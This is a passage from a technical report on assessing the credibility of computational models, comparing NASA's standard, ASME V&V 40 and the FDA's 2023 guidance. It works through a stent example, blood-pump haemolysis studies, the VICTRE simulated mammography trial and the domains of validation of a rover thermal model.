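| Validation: assessment | Equivalency of input parameters | Did the simulation use the same inputs as the physical test? |
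| Validation: assessment | Output comparison | Which outputs did the team compare, how rigorously, and how well did they agree? |
| Applicability | Relevance of the quantities of interest | Are the outputs that the team validated the ones that matter for the decision? |
| Applicability | Relevance of the validation activities to the context of use | How close were the tests to the situation that the question is about? |

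Users grade the parts of several factors separately. For output comparison, for instance, they give one grade for the rigour of the comparison and another for how well the results agreed. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* gives the number of factors as 23, apparently by counting the parts.

NASA has a single factor for validation, while V&V 40 has six, plus two for applicability. A weakness such as having only one test sample is therefore assessed separately instead of being hidden in an overall validation grade. But V&V 40 has no factors for independent review or for how well the team manages its work, and ASME says the standard offers no method for accounting for the modellers' expertise. None of its thirteen factors would have directly shown the inexperience of Boeing's Crater analyst.

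### Writing a gradation

For each factor the company needs a *gradation*, a list of possible activities in order of increasing rigour. V&V 40 contains examples, most of them with three levels and some with two or four. For the number of test samples, Pathmanathan (2024), in *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices*, reproduces this one:

| Level | Activity |
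|---|---|
| (a) | The team used a single sample |
| (b) | The team used multiple samples, but not enough to be statistically relevant |
| (c) | The team used a statistically relevant number of samples |

The company then picks the level that matches the model's risk. Low risk corresponds to (a), medium to (b) and high to (c), but the stent model's risk is medium-high, which falls between (b) and (c). An engineer from the device maker Stryker asked the FDA about such cases during the webinar. Pathmanathan answered that the default is to round up, though a company may argue that another level is sufficient. The stent company rounds up to (c).

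It still has to decide how many stents count as "statistically relevant". It plans to compress some stents in a machine and compare the force they exert with the force the model predicts. No two stents are quite identical, and the company expects the measured forces to have a standard deviation of 5 per cent. The measured average therefore has a margin of error, which at 95 per cent confidence is:

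margin = t · s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation, n is the number of stents, and t is a multiplier from statistical tables that shrinks as n grows. For three stents, t is 4.30 and the margin is 4.30 × 5 / √3, or about 12 per cent. For twelve stents, t is 2.20 and the margin is about 3 per cent. A single stent gives no information about variation, so the company could not calculate a margin.

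Suppose the model predicts a force 8 per cent below the measured average. With three stents, the company can't tell whether the model is wrong or whether it happened to test three stiff stents. With twelve, chance is an unlikely explanation, so the model's prediction is probably too low. The larger test makes the model look worse, but it lets the company estimate the error and allow for it.

The company doesn't have to use the standard's example. It could write its own gradation, perhaps because it suspects that stents vary more between production batches than within them:

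1. One stent.
2. Three stents from one batch.
3. Twelve stents from one batch.
4. Twelve stents from each of three batches.

Gradations differ from factor to factor. For the rigour of the output comparison, the subcommittee's draft had four levels. The lowest was to look at the test and simulation results side by side, and the second was to measure the differences between them. The third also included the uncertainty in either the test or the simulation, and the fourth included the uncertainty in both.

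The levels don't all have to match the risk. FDA staff said in the webinar that some will end up above the overall risk and some below it. The stent company might aim lower on software quality assurance, because it uses a commercial package that the vendor tests heavily, and higher on model inputs, because the strain depends strongly on the metal's properties.

Users can change the factors too. *A Credibility Assessment Plan for an In Silico Model* applies V&V 40 to a model that predicts how patients respond to different doses of new tuberculosis treatments. Such a model has little in common with a simulation of a metal part under load, and the plan has no separate entries for discretisation error or solver error. It uses other factors instead, such as "consistency and sample size", and sets a goal of low or medium for each group of factors.

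### Judging whether the evidence is enough

After the tests, the company compares what it achieved with its goals and judges whether the model is credible enough for the context of use. V&V 40 has no formula for this judgment. ASME describes the standard as a framework for applying "sound engineering judgment", not a step-by-step guide or a quantitative method. A presenter quoted by NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, said the standard should "make practitioners think about the evidence needed" and discuss it.

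The judgement depends partly on how close the prediction is to the point where the decision would change. The stent model predicts a safety factor of 1.5 for the worst size. If the predicted strain, like the predicted force, is 8 per cent too low, the true factor is about 1.4, still well above 1, so the evidence is good enough. But if the model had predicted a factor of 1.05, the same error would bring it down to 0.97 and the stent might crack, so the same evidence would not be good enough.

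The company's evidence is weakest on the applicability factors. The company measured the force exerted by the whole stent, but its question depends on the strain at particular points in the struts. A model could predict the overall force well and still get the strain wrong at one sharp corner. The tests also took place in a machine, not in an artery. Researchers have proposed methods for judging how much such differences matter, but under V&V 40 the company would largely have to rely on engineering judgement. Its physical fatigue test helps because it shows whether the stent cracks without relying on the model's strain predictions.

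ASME has not replaced the 2018 edition, although FDA staff said in the webinar that the subcommittee wants a future version to clarify how to match levels to intermediate risks. ASME has published a companion, *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (ASME, 2026), which takes a model through the whole procedure. The model is of a tibial tray, the part of an artificial knee that sits on top of the shin bone. Engineers use it to find which size of tray is the worst case for fatigue, so that they know which one to test physically. The companion is numbered VVUQ 40.1 because ASME has added uncertainty quantification to the name of the series, according to its standards brochure (ASME, 2026).

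### The FDA's guidance of 2023

The FDA published its final guidance in November 2023 because submissions "often lack a clear rationale" for believing that a model is credible for its context of use. The guidance covers most routes to the US market for devices, as well as clinical studies of investigational devices. It isn't binding, and the word "should" in it indicates a recommendation. In models that combine physics with machine learning, it covers only the physics-based parts.

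A manufacturer that follows the guidance goes through nine steps:

1. State the question of interest.
2. State the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Identify the evidence that could support the model's credibility.
5. Choose credibility factors for each piece of evidence, write a gradation for each factor and set a goal.
6. Explain why the planned evidence would be enough if the results turn out as expected.
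7. Carry out the plan.
8. Judge whether the evidence obtained is in fact enough.
9. Write a report on the model's credibility.

The first three steps come directly from V&V 40, and the main addition is in step 4. Pathmanathan says V&V 40 is written on the implicit assumption that a company will validate its model against new, well-controlled bench tests, which are physical tests in a laboratory. Such tests suit the stent. They also suit models of how much a metal implant heats up during an MRI scan, because clinical data on the absorbed energy and damage would be very hard to get.

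Bench tests are less useful when the model represents a patient. Some device software uses data such as a scan to simulate a particular patient so that a doctor can choose a treatment, and in many such cases only clinical or animal data make sense as a comparator. In an *in silico clinical trial*, researchers test a simulated device on a group of simulated patients. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* notes that V&V 40 assumes a single comparator, which is awkward for a trial that combines models of the device, the patients and more. *Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials* proposes gathering evidence for each model separately before assessing the whole trial.

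The FDA therefore defines *credibility evidence* broadly, as any evidence that could support a model's credibility, and sorts it into eight categories. *Adapting modeling and simulation credibility standards to computational systems biology* describes an earlier version with ten. The eight in the final guidance are:

| Category | What the manufacturer provides |
|---|---|
| 1. Code verification | Tests for bugs and other faults in the software |
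| 2. Model calibration | Agreement between the model and the data that the team used to tune it |
| 3. Bench test validation | A comparison with laboratory tests |
| 4. In vivo validation | A comparison with data from animals or patients |
| 5. Population-based validation | A comparison between a group of simulated patients and data on a real population |
| 6. Emergent model behaviour | Realistic behaviour that the team did not build into the model |
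| 7. Model plausibility | Reasons to think that the equations, assumptions and inputs are sound |
| 8. Calculation verification or uncertainty quantification under the conditions of use | Estimates of numerical error or uncertainty for the simulations that will inform the decision |

Population-based validation compares simulated patients with real ones as a group, not one by one. For example, a team might check that the sizes and pumping rates of a thousand virtual hearts have the same distribution as in real patients. A model could pass this check even if some of its virtual hearts were unlike any real person's, so the check is weaker evidence about any one patient than a direct comparison would be.

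The FDA says the categories are a communication tool, not a ranking. It recommends that every submission include evidence on code verification and numerical error, and either validation or other evidence that the model can reproduce real-world behaviour. Pathmanathan's slides for the webinar (2024) list calibration, emergent behaviour and plausibility as the alternatives to validation. A manufacturer could therefore follow this recommendation without comparing its model with any independent data. Its case would then depend on whether reviewers accepted its reasoning in steps 6 and 8.

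Labelling the evidence does make this kind of weakness easier to see. The FDA counts a comparison as validation only if its data are independent of the data used to build the model. Engineers had also used the small test pieces to calibrate Crater, so comparisons with them would belong in category 2, and a reviewer would notice that categories 3 to 5 were empty.

### Agreeing the plan before doing the work

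The FDA doesn't say in the guidance how credible a model has to be for any particular type of submission. Pathmanathan said in the webinar that manufacturers have to settle this case by case, probably in discussion with the FDA office that will review the device. The guidance places that discussion after step 6, when the manufacturer has a complete plan but has not yet run the tests. The FDA recommends presenting the plan in a *Q-Submission*, a formal request for the agency's feedback.

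The stent company would send in its question, context of use, risk rating and planned tests, and explain why it thinks twelve stents and a fatigue test on one size are sufficient. FDA staff might reply that they consider the model's influence high, because the company uses it to choose which size to test. Adding another size to the fatigue test would cost the company much less at this stage than after a rejected submission. So the manufacturer has to propose how much evidence is enough, and the regulator mostly responds to that proposal.

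A Q-Submission is optional. The FDA encourages it most for novel uses of modelling and also recommends early discussion when a manufacturer combines a physics-based model with machine learning.

In step 8, after the tests, the manufacturer judges whether the evidence it has collected is sufficient. It should ask whether it has tested all the relevant features of the model, how the predictions compare with any safety threshold, and what the model's limitations are. If it has missed a goal, it can still argue that the results are adequate. A NASA manager can accept a missed threshold on behalf of the project, but a device company has to persuade an outside reviewer.

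The FDA recommends a self-contained report on the model's credibility, separate from the report on the simulation results. In its suggested outline, the manufacturer first describes the device, its proposed medical use and the model, then gives the question, context of use and risk. For each piece of evidence, the manufacturer states the category, factors, gradations, goals, levels achieved, methods and results. The report ends with the judgement of adequacy, the limitations and the conclusions. The 2016 guidance still applies to the simulation study.

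Finn Donaldson, who leads an FDA review team, said in the webinar that the evidence required for established uses such as the stent should stay about the same under the guidance, and that companies would mainly have to be more explicit about how they assessed credibility. He expected the guidance to affect novel uses most. His colleague Brent Craven expected the biggest effect in areas where bench tests are impractical, such as clinical and animal studies.

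### Fixed levels or self-written ones

Under both NASA's standard and V&V 40, the model's developers decide which level each factor has to reach. The main difference is that a company using V&V 40 also defines the levels, whereas a NASA project uses the ones in NASA's standard.

The V&V 40 subcommittee started out closer to NASA's design. An April 2012 draft in its slides had levels numbered 1 to 5 for every aspect of the model, from the device's geometry to the design of the experiment, with higher levels for higher-risk uses. By February 2014 the subcommittee had a separate list of activities for each factor, running from low to high credibility, as in the published standard.

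The chief benefit of fixed levels is that they mean the same thing everywhere. A NASA manager who has learned what level 2 for validation means can compare a thermal model with a landing model, or this year's version with last year's. A team also can't adjust the definitions to suit its evidence, as it can under V&V 40. For example, a competitor of the stent company could write a gradation of one stent, two to four stents, and five or more. After testing five, it could report the highest level, although its margin of error would be twice that of the company that tested twelve. Neither company would have broken a rule, but their grades would not be comparable.

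A user-written gradation can, however, address what matters for a particular device. NASA's validation levels do not depend directly on the number of test samples, so testing three stents could earn the same grade as testing twelve, even though the number tested determines whether the company can detect an error of 8 per cent. The stent model would also probably never reach NASA's level 4, however careful the bench tests, because nobody can readily measure the strain in a strut inside a living patient. The low grade would accurately reflect that missing measurement, but it would not help the company decide how many stents to test.

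V&V 40 also ties evidence to risk more directly than NASA's standard does. A high-risk model should have high credibility goals, and a company that sets lower ones has to explain why. NASA sets no minimum grade, even for the most critical models. The FDA's drug centre has considered V&V 40 for drug development, partly because it is so general.

Because companies can write their own levels, V&V 40 works best when somebody outside the company checks them. An FDA reviewer can see that the competitor's top level is five stents and ask for more, even before the tests if the competitor sends in its plan. A company that uses V&V 40 only for internal decisions has no such reviewer unless it appoints one. NASA's teams often grade their own models, but NASA's levels are fixed, so a manager can at least hold the teams to the published definitions.

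Fixed levels would be easier to write for a single type of device. Engineers could agree, for instance, on how many stents to compress and how many batches they should come from, a requirement that would make no sense for a model of a landing spacecraft. Pathmanathan argues that the field will need such prescriptive standards for particular devices, in addition to the general framework. Companies making the same kind of device would then be graded on the same scale, which could include the details that NASA's definitions leave out.

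## What have assessments of real models found?

Few credibility assessments of real models have been published. For ventricular assist devices, which are pumps implanted to support a failing heart, *Establishing the Credibility of Computational Models of Blood Pumps* (Goodin and Taskin, 2026) reports a limited number of V&V 40 case studies and describes two. The better known is the blood-pump study that Morrison and colleagues published in 2019 to illustrate the standard.

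### One blood pump, two uses

A centrifugal blood pump moves blood with a fast-spinning rotor. In the narrow gaps around the rotor, neighbouring layers of blood flow at very different speeds, and the resulting shear stress can tear red blood cells open and release haemoglobin into the plasma, a process called haemolysis. Working kidneys can clear some damaged cells, so some haemolysis is tolerable, but the pump's maker has to show that it stays at an acceptable level.

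Morrison and colleagues considered two hypothetical products based on a pump that FDA researchers and their collaborators had designed as a public benchmark. One circulates a patient's blood during cardiopulmonary bypass in heart surgery, and the other is a ventricular assist device for short-term use. For both, the question of interest was whether the haemolysis levels are acceptable for the intended use. Both assessments used the same model, which calculates how blood flows through the pump and then applies a formula to estimate haemolysis from shear stress and exposure time.

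For the bypass pump, the model was used to find the two combinations of flow and rotor speed likely to cause the most blood damage. The plan was then to measure haemolysis in the laboratory at those two conditions and at a third with low flow. If the model overestimated the damage by half, the measurements would show it.

The assist device has to work at 2 to 6 litres a minute and 2,500 to 3,500 revolutions a minute. The team also wanted the model to predict haemolysis at two extreme conditions where it had no blood tests. The safety case at those conditions rested on the model alone, so the team rated the model's influence as high. It also rated the consequence as high, because a patient may need surgery to replace a pump that destroys too many blood cells. These ratings put the model risk at 5 on a scale of 1 to 5.

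The team estimated the numerical error in the velocities and the haemolysis, and tested the haemolysis formula against published benchmark problems. It validated the model with velocity measurements in a transparent blood substitute and haemolysis tests with pig or human blood, repeating each five times per condition. It also ran the same blood tests on an assist device already on the market and used that device's haemolysis as the threshold, so a score of 1 meant as much blood damage as the marketed device caused. The team then ran a Monte Carlo analysis to see how uncertainty in the fluid's properties, the flow rate and the rotor speed affected the predictions.

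Goodin and Taskin point out that the haemolysis results, both measured and simulated, are hypothetical. The pump stays below the threshold at one of the three tested conditions. At the other two, the uncertainty is wide enough that the true value may lie above 1. The team was willing to call one of the two untested conditions safe, assuming that the model's error there was similar to its error at the condition where the pump stayed below the threshold. It would not call the other one safe because too many sources of uncertainty remained. The team concluded that the predictions were not credible enough over the whole operating range, and that the maker would need more evidence, such as animal tests or further comparison with a marketed pump.

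Part of that doubt has little to do with the model, because blood tests had already left the pump's safety unresolved in two of the three conditions they covered. A perfect simulation of the untested conditions would not have settled those two. The example shows that an honest assessment can find the evidence insufficient. Because its numbers are invented, it doesn't show how accurate such models are in practice.

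### Twenty-four simulations of the same pump

FDA researchers and their collaborators built physical copies of a benchmark blood pump, measured it at six operating conditions, and invited modellers around the world to predict the results before the measurements came out. Participants received the pump's geometry, the properties of the blood and some data on the incoming flow, and made all other modelling choices themselves. In *Results of the Interlaboratory Computational Fluid Dynamics Study*, Ponnaluri, Hariharan and colleagues (2022) compared the 24 submissions with the measurements.

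The submissions did best on the pressure the pump generates. Ten of the 24 came within two standard deviations of the measured average at all six conditions. None of those ten also predicted blood velocity to within 20 per cent in every region and condition the FDA's team analysed, although one missed by less than a percentage point in a single region.

Haemolysis was much harder to predict. Only eight submissions included it, probably because simulation packages generally have no haemolysis model and users have to add their own. Ponnaluri and colleagues excluded two of the eight because of suspected reporting errors. Of the remaining six, one was within one standard deviation of the measurements at every condition. The other five made 30 predictions between them, of which eight were that close. Many of the other 22 were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

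Nearly all the participants who predicted haemolysis used some version of the same formula:

HI = A · τ^β · t^α

HI is the fraction of haemoglobin that the cells release in one pass through the pump, τ is the shear stress and t is how long the blood is exposed to it. Researchers obtain A, β and α by fitting the formula to experiments, and the published values vary widely. If A is ten times too large, every prediction is ten times too large. But A drops out when a modeller compares two operating conditions of the same pump:

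HI₁ / HI₂ = (τ₁ / τ₂)^β · (t₁ / t₂)^α

A real calculation adds up the damage over the whole pump, where the stress varies from place to place, but A still cancels. This probably explains much of why participants did better on relative haemolysis, which is the damage at each condition divided by the damage at 6 litres and 3,500 revolutions a minute. For one group of five submissions, 20 of 25 relative predictions fell within one standard deviation of the measurements.

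The ratios are enough to find the bypass pump's worst operating conditions, because the model only has to rank them. To show that the assist device is safe at a condition nobody has tested, the model has to predict the level of haemolysis correctly. The hypothetical assessment divided the simulated haemolysis by the damage observed in a different pump, so an error in A would remain in the ratio. A manufacturer could set A by tuning it to blood tests on its own pump, which Goodin and Taskin describe as the usual practice, but it would then need other tests for validation.

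The submission that got haemolysis right everywhere overpredicted the pump's pressure at all six conditions, and many of its velocities were well off. Ponnaluri and colleagues suspect that a lucky choice of coefficients made up for the wrong flow. The result supports their recommendation to validate every quantity of interest over the whole operating range.

The simulations divided the pump into anywhere from about half a million to 76.5 million cells, and the number of cells did not correlate strongly with error. Finer cells do reduce numerical error, as Ponnaluri and colleagues caution, but the participants differed in so many other choices that the effect was obscured. Simulating the rotor's motion did matter in places. At 6 litres a minute and 2,500 revolutions a minute, the measurements show fast-moving blood reaching the pump's housing. All the simulations with a turning rotor reproduced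 this, and none of those with a frozen rotor did.

The study wasn't a V&V 40 assessment, since nobody stated a context of use or rated the risk. The participants were volunteers working blind on someone else's pump, and a manufacturer with its own test rig and months to work would hopefully do better. Even so, the haemolysis results make it hard to accept an unvalidated prediction of absolute blood damage. The real benchmark pump also caused significantly more haemolysis than the clinical pump that the FDA's researchers tested beside it, so the hypothetical assessment might well have ended worse for the pump if it had used real data.

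The FDA now offers the haemolysis measurements to other modellers. According to its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, the measurements can support validation only for the shapes of the benchmark pump and a benchmark nozzle, and a company may still have to verify and validate its model for its own device.

### A favourable verdict for a modest use

Goodin and Taskin's other case reached a better result. It concerns a model of blood flow in the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, after surgeons have attached an assist device to its tip. A badly chosen pump speed can leave the patient with too little blood flow, or with an aortic valve that never opens. Blood may then stagnate and clot. The question was whether a given speed lets the valve open fully and delivers enough blood, for the range of heart rates and ejection fractions expected in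 patients with heart failure. (The ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the ventricle expels with each beat.)

The modellers intended the results for design engineers at an early stage. They rated the model's influence as low because animal tests and clinical trials would follow. They rated the consequence of a wrong answer as high because it could indirectly contribute to a death. The resulting risk was medium, 3 out of 5 on the same scale.

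To verify the code, they simulated two textbook flows in a tube that have exact solutions, and the error stayed below 2.4 per cent. For validation, they ran six experiments on a bench rig that imitates the heart and circulation with a pump attached, varying the heart rate, ejection fraction and pump speed. The model agreed best with the rig in the middle of the range and worst at high pump speed. It passed because it met or exceeded the goals for a medium risk, though it didn't reach the top level on every credibility factor. Goodin and Taskin add that a riskier use, in which the model influenced safety decisions, would need the maximum scores.

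The value of that verdict depends heavily on the context of use. The model was meant to reproduce the bench experiments and extend them to more combinations of settings. The rig is an excellent comparator for that purpose, and it also supplied some of the model's inputs, but no patient's heart was involved. The modellers then predicted the range of pump speeds at which the valve still opens and total flow is adequate. An engineer can use that range to decide what to try next in the laboratory. If a doctor used it to set a patient's pump, the model's influence would no longer be low, and the same six experiments would not be enough evidence.

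### Trials on simulated patients

Model credibility matters more in in silico clinical trials because their results can stand in for evidence from people. V&V 40 doesn't fit these trials well, so *A risk and credibility framework for in silico clinical trials* (2023) adapts it. The framework rates the risk of a simulated trial by its scope, coverage and severity. The validation data should come from a clinical study. Assessors check whether that study had enough patients to give a clear result, whether the study and the model reflect the variation among real patients, how closely inputs and outputs agree between the two, and how similar the device in the study is to the one in the simulated trial.

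The framework's case study is a high-risk simulated trial. A team had planned a clinical validation for it but had not yet carried it out, and the plan fell short of the credibility goals. This is probably the most useful kind of failure to find, since the team could still add patients or measurements, or decide that the simulated trial wasn't worth the cost of validating it. Because the team hadn't done the validation, the case study doesn't show how accurate the model is.

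*Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* (Badano, Graff and colleagues, 2018) reports the VICTRE study, in which FDA researchers repeated a human trial entirely by computer. Siemens had run the original trial to support its application to use tomosynthesis in place of mammography for breast screening on one of its machines. Ordinary digital mammography takes a flat X-ray image. Tomosynthesis takes a series of exposures from different angles, and a computer uses them to reconstruct the breast in slices.

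They generated 3,000 virtual breasts with randomly arranged tissue, in four density classes, and used software to squeeze each one as a technician would. They lost 14 to computing errors. They placed lesions in 1,944 of the others, up to eight per breast. Half were solid masses and half clusters of microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium. Software then traced X-rays through each breast for both techniques and passed the images to 30 simulated readers, programs that rate how likely an image is to contain a lesion.

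The outcome was the AUC, the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen image with a lesion as more suspicious than a randomly chosen image without one. A reader who guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. The figures in brackets are standard errors.

| | Simulated trial | Human trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,986 | 326 |
| Readers | 30 programs | 31 radiologists |
| AUC, mammography | 0.90 | 0.82 |
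| AUC, tomosynthesis | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Gain from tomosynthesis, all lesions | +0.059 (0.006) | +0.043 (0.017) |
| Gain, masses | +0.090 (0.008) | +0.065 (0.017) |
| Gain, microcalcifications | +0.027 (0.004) | −0.047 (0.032) |

Badano and colleagues had adjusted the lesions in advance until simulated mammography performed about as well as mammography had in published studies, so the mammography score is partly a result of calibration. They did not look at tomosynthesis while developing the models, so its gain over mammography is a fair test. The simulated trial passed that test for all lesions together: the simulated and clinical gains differ by 0.016, less than one standard error of the difference.

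For microcalcifications, the trials point in opposite directions, and their results differ by 0.074, a little over twice the standard error of the difference. Chance could produce that gap, particularly since the radiologists reported only 29 calcified lesions, but it isn't the most likely explanation. Badano and colleagues count the subgroup results as consistent because tomosynthesis helped more with masses than with calcifications in both trials. It did, but calling the results consistent on that basis is generous. They suggest that the trials differed because virtual patients don't move, so small specks look sharper than in a real image, and because the human trial counted any lesion with some calcium in it as calcified.

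The mammography scores by type of lesion suggest that the simulated calcifications were too easy to see. With ordinary mammography, the programs scored 0.97 on them and the radiologists scored 0.80. Tomosynthesis could therefore raise the programs' score by at most 0.03, and it raised it by nearly that much. The task was also easier because every mass was a copy of one shape and every cluster a copy of another. According to *In silico imaging clinical trials*, the programs also knew the target's shape and location beforehand, whereas radiologists have to search. For masses, the simplifications seem to have affected both techniques about equally, so the difference between them came out roughly right, much as A cancels in the haemolysis ratio. The calcification results show that simplifications don't always affect both techniques equally.

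Badano and colleagues conclude that an assessment of these two devices based on the simulated data would have been similar to the FDA's actual decision, though they add that this finding doesn't apply directly to other machines. They are right about the overall comparison, but the simulated and human results differed on whether tomosynthesis misses more calcifications. The simulation confidently indicated that it doesn't, while the human data suggested, with uncertainty, that it does. The simulated trial took 1.75 years, compared with about four for the human trial, and by their estimate used a third of the resources. They present the method as a complement to human trials.

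VICTRE had no formal risk rating, and no approval depended on it. If a company submitted such a study in place of a human trial, the model's influence would be the highest possible. The comparison with the Siemens trial would count as population-based validation under the FDA's later guidance.

### What outsiders can see of NASA's grades

NASA's standard is ten years older than V&V 40, but its grades are harder to find. Besides Orion's water landing, the handbook's writers tried the standard on three other live projects: the sloshing of propellant in Orion's tanks, the thrust oscillation of the Ares rocket (a pulsing in the booster that could shake the crew), and the descent of the Mars Science Laboratory, the mission that put the Curiosity rover on Mars. Engineers can repeatedly drop a test capsule into a pool, but they can't rehearse a complete Mars landing on Earth, where gravity is stronger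 and the air far thicker, so decisions about the descent depend much more on the model.

The current edition of the handbook has no section on these four trials. It uses shorter examples to illustrate single steps, including a sample placard and a prediction of electrical power on the International Space Station. The standard does not require projects to publish their grades. The grades go to the decision maker, for whom they are intended, so outsiders cannot tell how often NASA's models miss their thresholds or how often a manager accepts the shortfall.

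### Where the measurements came from, and which cases get published

All these assessments compare a model with measurements, but the thing measured is rarely the thing the decision is about:

| Case | What the team measured | What the decision concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pump, hypothetical assessment | The pump itself, on the bench, with pig or human blood | The pump in a patient |
| Blood pump, blind study | The pump itself, on the bench, with pig blood | No decision |
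| Assist device in the ventricle | A rig imitating the heart and circulation | Pump speeds for further development |
| VICTRE | Real women and real machines | Replacing mammography with tomosynthesis |

Only VICTRE had data from patients. On NASA's scale, the pump tests would count as the real system in a representative environment, which allows at most level 3 for validation. The rig would count as a representative system, which allows level 2. Other simulated trials have similar gaps. One of the eight reviewed in *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* tested a flow diverter, a device placed in a brain artery to make an aneurysm close up. The trial used 82 artery shapes, each at normal and at high blood pressure. The simulation can't show whether an aneurysm closes, so the researchers counted treatment as successful if the blood inside the aneurysm slowed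 by more than 35 per cent.

The need for patient data will grow as modeling shifts from products to individual patients. According to *Credibility Assessment of the Patient-Specific Modeling of the Aneurysmal Ascending Thoracic Aorta*, regulators treat a digital twin, a model of one patient that helps a doctor choose a treatment, as a software medical device whose predictive accuracy must be certified.

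The models also did better at comparing two things than at estimating absolute levels, and better in the middle of the tested range than at its edge. Assessors judged the models favourably for uses that needed only these strengths, such as choosing between two imaging techniques or guiding a design. The outcome depended a good deal on how the context of use was defined.

The published cases are also a selected group and probably make the field look better than it is. Device companies send their assessments to the FDA, and a company whose model falls short has little reason to publish the result. The eight simulated trials in the review were chosen to show the range of methods, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. Goodin and Taskin work for SimuTech, a firm that promotes simulation to device makers, and VICTRE's team was testing a method that the FDA was keen to develop. This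 doesn't make their results wrong, and both groups report weaknesses openly. But the two cases clearly judged insufficient were a pump with invented data and a study that nobody had yet run, so nobody lost a product as a result.

The blind study of the benchmark pump is the least prone to this kind of selection, and it is also the study in which the models look worst. Participants committed to their predictions before they saw the measurements, and the organisers reported the bad predictions along with the good ones.

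## How far beyond its tested conditions can a model be trusted?

The hypothetical blood-pump assessment depended on predictions for two operating conditions that nobody had tested. Engineers build models largely to predict what happens in untested conditions. But the further a use is from the tested conditions, the weaker the tests are as evidence for it. NASA and ASME both ask assessors to judge that distance.

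### Regions where a model has support

NASA's *domain of verification* normally lies between a model's limits and its domain of validation. It covers the conditions in which the team has established that the software solves the model's equations correctly and accurately enough, whether or not the results agree with a referent. NASA also defines the real system's *domain of operation*, which covers every condition in which the system has operated or is meant to operate.

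Suppose the lunar rover's thermal model cannot run for ground colder than −220 °C because its table of insulation properties stops there. The engineers have checked its numerical errors down to −200 °C, and their coldest chamber test was at −170 °C. The ground at the landing site cools to −190 °C, so the domain of operation extends 20 degrees past the domain of validation but stays within the domain of verification. The engineers have good reason to think that the computer solves the equations properly at −190 °C, but no measurements to show that the equations describe the rover correctly at that temperature.

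In its handbook, NASA advises teams against comparing a model with measurements in conditions where they have not yet verified it, because agreement may hide errors they have not found. Each output can also have its own domain of validation. For example, a rover's model might match the measured battery temperature at −170 °C but the wheel-hub temperature only down to −120 °C.

A domain of validation includes conditions that nobody tested, because it covers the region between the points where the model agreed with tests. If the model matched chamber tests at −70, −120 and −170 °C, the domain also includes −145 °C. Engineers who use the model there assume that nothing unusual happens between the tested temperatures, which is usually safer than assuming the same beyond them.

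### Accepting a use, refusing it or labelling the results

In the use assessment, assessors grade how well a proposed use fits these regions and how closely it resembles earlier uses. A use has to meet both conditions in a row to reach that level:

| Level | Where the proposed use lies | How it compares with earlier uses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Within the domain of validation | Nearly identical |
| 3 | Within the domain of verification | Minor differences |
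| 2 | Within the model's limits | Moderate differences |
| 1 | The model's type, field and purpose match the use, its assumptions are acceptable, and it can produce the outputs needed | Substantially different, or no earlier uses |

The rover's landing site lies within the domain of verification, which would be enough for level 3, but the grade is 2 because the engineers consider the change from a warmer site a moderate difference.

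Under the second condition, a new model would get only level 1 even if engineers had validated it in exactly the conditions of its first use. The first condition is more lenient, because a use can reach level 3 with no measurements in the relevant conditions, provided that it resembles earlier uses and the numerical errors are small. A decision maker who sees a 3 here should therefore look at the validation grade as well.

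Analysts would normally refuse a proposed use that breaks one of the model's assumptions. The project can then choose another model, run more tests or ask a narrower question. It can also go ahead, since NASA requires only that the team record the outcome and warn the decision maker if it is unfavourable. NASA's wording is stricter about the model's limits, which a use "must always" respect, although its list of problems that call for a warning includes exceeding them. NASA also recommends in its handbook that programmers build in automatic checks, for instance to detect an input that runs past the end of a lookup table.

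A team that uses a model outside its permissible uses, or outside the domains of verification and validation, has to put a placard on the results. The placard gives the type of limit exceeded, the extent of the breach, and the effect on the results. The first two are simple to fill in. The effect, such as the rover's extra error of one or two degrees, is a prediction about how the model behaves where nobody has checked it, so it needs support from something other than the tests. A poor estimate could still satisfy the rule, so the decision maker should ask where the estimate came from.

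NASA does not treat work outside the domain of validation as misconduct. According to the handbook, such work is common in exploration and research, and teams should extend the domain by further testing whenever they can. They can also extend it with data from operations if a prediction beyond the tested range turns out to be right. Telemetry from the rover's first lunar night could extend the domain in this way for later nights, but the first night would still depend on the extrapolation.

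Models of systems that are already operating have a great advantage because their predictions can be checked against data from the real system. The handbook describes a model that predicts how much current the International Space Station's solar arrays produce when other parts of the station shade them. The modellers simplified the station's shape and left out most of the light that nearby hardware reflects, but their predictions matched video stills and telemetry from orbit. NASA says this model would earn level 4 for validation. NASA's plotted comparison covers only about an hour of orbital time, so a strict assessor might want data from more sun angles before accepting that level, and those data could be collected from the station.

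### From the bench to the body

A device company often cannot test a model's predictions directly in patients. Pathmanathan, Gray and colleagues (2017), in *Applicability Analysis of Validation Evidence for Biomedical Computational Models*, give ethics, technology and cost as possible reasons. The company then has to argue that evidence from one setting is relevant in another, which V&V 40 covers with its two applicability factors.

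One factor is the relevance of the quantities of interest. *In silico trials* explains that a validation test can compare only quantities that people can measure, while the decision may depend on a quantity deep in the body that they can't measure. The stent company, for example, measured the force of a whole stent but needed the strain in its struts. The other factor is the relevance of the validation activities to the context of use. Assessors compare the inputs of the intended use, such as blood pressure or device size, with the range of inputs that the tests covered.

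The same model can get the top grade on one factor but not the other. In *Design and execution of a verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification plan*, the team behind the heart-pump model graded both factors with letters, starting at A for the least rigorous. The quantities of interest got a C, the top grade, because the model was meant to predict total blood flow and the opening of the aortic valve, and the team had validated those outputs. The validation activities also got a C, but on a scale that went up to D, because the tests covered only some of the conditions in the context of use.

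Neither grade gives an assessor a way to judge whether a test result supports a prediction about a patient. Pathmanathan and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no well-established method existed, and proposed a step-by-step *applicability analysis*. It suits models of implants with a long wire, or lead, such as pacemakers. During an MRI scan, the scanner's radio waves can drive a current along the lead and heat the tissue at its tip. The manufacturer wants to predict the highest temperature that any patient's tissue might reach. It tests its model by placing the implant in a phantom, a container of salt water that stands in for the body, and measuring how much the water warms.

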